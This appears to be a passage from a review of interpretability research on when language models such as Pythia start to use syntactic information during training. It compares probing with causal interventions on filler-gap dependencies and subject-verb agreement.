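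At 19 checkpoints, they used distributed alignment search (DAS) to find a direction that carries this difference. They then swapped its value between sentences and measured how much the swap changed the gap in log probability between a final punctuation mark and a continuation such as "him". For questions, the effect rose from about 0.8 after 1 million tokens to about 3 after 10 million and 10.6 after 100 million. It passed 8, their threshold for a strong effect, after about 50 million.

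| Direction trained on | Tested on | Effect after 100 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Questions | 10.6 |
| Topicalised sentences | Topicalised sentences | 9.8 |
| Topicalised sentences | Questions | 7.8 |
| Questions | Topicalised sentences | 6.2 |

The transfer between constructions suggests that the model handles them partly in the same way. Desai and Nair found that directions learned from questions transferred less well than those learned from other constructions, but the difference disappeared when the model trained for longer. They had expected directions learned from questions to transfer better because questions are far more common.

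The curve could rise even if the model didn't come to rely more on this direction. Swapping all the activations would shift the model's preference by the full difference between the two sentences, and that difference usually grows as a model's predictions improve. Dividing the effect by this difference, as in the formula for sufficiency, would separate the two explanations. The effects also lack the control-task correction that Arora and colleagues applied to DAS. Desai and Nair note that punctuation could have influenced the results.

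The researchers conclude that the model needs far more text than children do to learn these dependencies. Children show some sensitivity to them at about 18 months, while the 10-million-token checkpoint corresponds to the input of a child between two and five. How far the model lags depends on the thresholds for a strong effect, which the researchers took from results for finished Pythia models.

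Arora and colleagues had also tracked filler-gap dependencies and negative polarity items such as "ever" through the training of Pythia-1B. They concluded that the mechanisms for both emerged early and in discrete stages. Desai and Nair may have seen a steady rise in the child-scale model because they reported the largest effect in any layer, which can grow smoothly even while the model adds new steps for moving the information between words.

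### Readable information that did not steer the model

Xun compared the point at which a probe can read a variable with the point at which shifting the model's activations along the probe's direction changes the answer. The study is less relevant to syntax than its design suggests, because its four types of tasks examine how a model chooses answers when the prompt's format, distracting cues or a prior bias interferes.

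The intervention adds the probe's direction *ŵ*, scaled to length 1, to the model's activations:

$$h' = h + \lambda \hat{w}.$$

Xun compared the effect with that of random directions of the same length. In 43 of the 48 combinations of model size and checkpoint, the effect was within two standard deviations of the random results. Five fell outside that range, compared with about two expected by chance. Four of the five were negative, meaning the push made the correct answer less likely, and these came at steps 1,000 or 2,000. The only positive one, in the 12-billion-parameter model at step 8,000, was gone by step 16,000.

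Xun concludes that probes can decode information from a model before that information causally affects the model's behavior. The study could hardly have found the opposite order, because its probes already performed at ceiling at the first checkpoint.

Xun's preregistered hypotheses also remained undecided. The estimated relation between model size and onset was 0.24 (95% CI −0.60 to 0.87), and only three of the six sizes showed the specified trend over training. A smaller replication on two sizes of OLMo-2 had results in the same direction, but under the study's rules it could count only as weak evidence.

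The models may still use the information along another direction or at another position. The test was also insensitive in the largest models, those with 6.9 and 12 billion parameters. In these models, a random push typically had an effect of about 0.03, larger than the biggest effect of any probe direction in the whole study (0.016).

Arora and colleagues, by contrast, changed syntactic predictions in fully trained Pythia models by intervening along probe directions. They replaced the activations' component along the direction with its value from another sentence, whereas Xun added a fixed amount. In the final 12-billion-parameter checkpoint, the typical component along the probe's direction was 2.16, so Xun's push of length 1 was less than half as large. But Xun also found no effect at the other strengths tested, so the size of the push probably doesn't fully explain the different results.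 The difference in tasks may matter more.

### Which results date the start of use

To find when a model starts using syntactic information, researchers need a checkpoint where an intervention has no effect and a later one where the same intervention has a clear effect. Yao and colleagues come closest to providing such a pair. In Pythia-1B, they swapped only the information that an attention head took from the subject's position. For head 7 of layer 15, the effect rose from 0.006 at step 256 to 0.391 at step 1,000, and for head 2 it rose from −0.012 to 0.446. The model therefore probably began to use the subject's number in these sentences between those steps, after roughly 0.5 to 2.1 billion tokens.

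The earlier limit is less certain because these ratios divide by a number close to zero at step 256. The low accuracy at step 512 doesn't narrow the interval, because a model can use the subject's number and still fail a pair. Suppose the log probability of "is" exceeds that of "are" by 2.0 after "The key to the cabinet" and by 1.6 after "The keys to the cabinet". The plural subject has reduced the model's preference for "is", but not enough to make "are" more likely. A model may also start using number at different times in different sentences. Bayazit and colleagues saw signs that Pythia-1B learned agreement with irregular plurals by about step 512, before it learned agreement across distracting clauses.

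In the child-scale model, the filler-gap effect grows from almost nothing, but the point at which it counts as present depends on the threshold. The effect reaches a threshold of 3 after about 10 million training tokens and a threshold of 8 after about 50 million.

The other findings concern changes after use had begun, including the falling neuron counts and the new head in Pythia-1B, the replaced heads in the circuits Tigges and colleagues studied, and the features that gained influence after accuracy had levelled off. The reversal in *Copying Before Suppression* is also a change of mechanism, because the repeated name already affected the model's predictions when it was making them worse. Xun's results don't date the start of use or a change of mechanism.

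The interval for Pythia-1B ends at about the step where average syntactic probe scores begin to rise in the smaller Pythia models. Those probes were trained on labels other than number, so the comparison doesn't show that the model used number before a probe could decode it. Measuring the delay between decoding and use would require a number probe and a head swap on the same sentences at steps 256, 512 and 1,000, and preferably at extra checkpoints in between.
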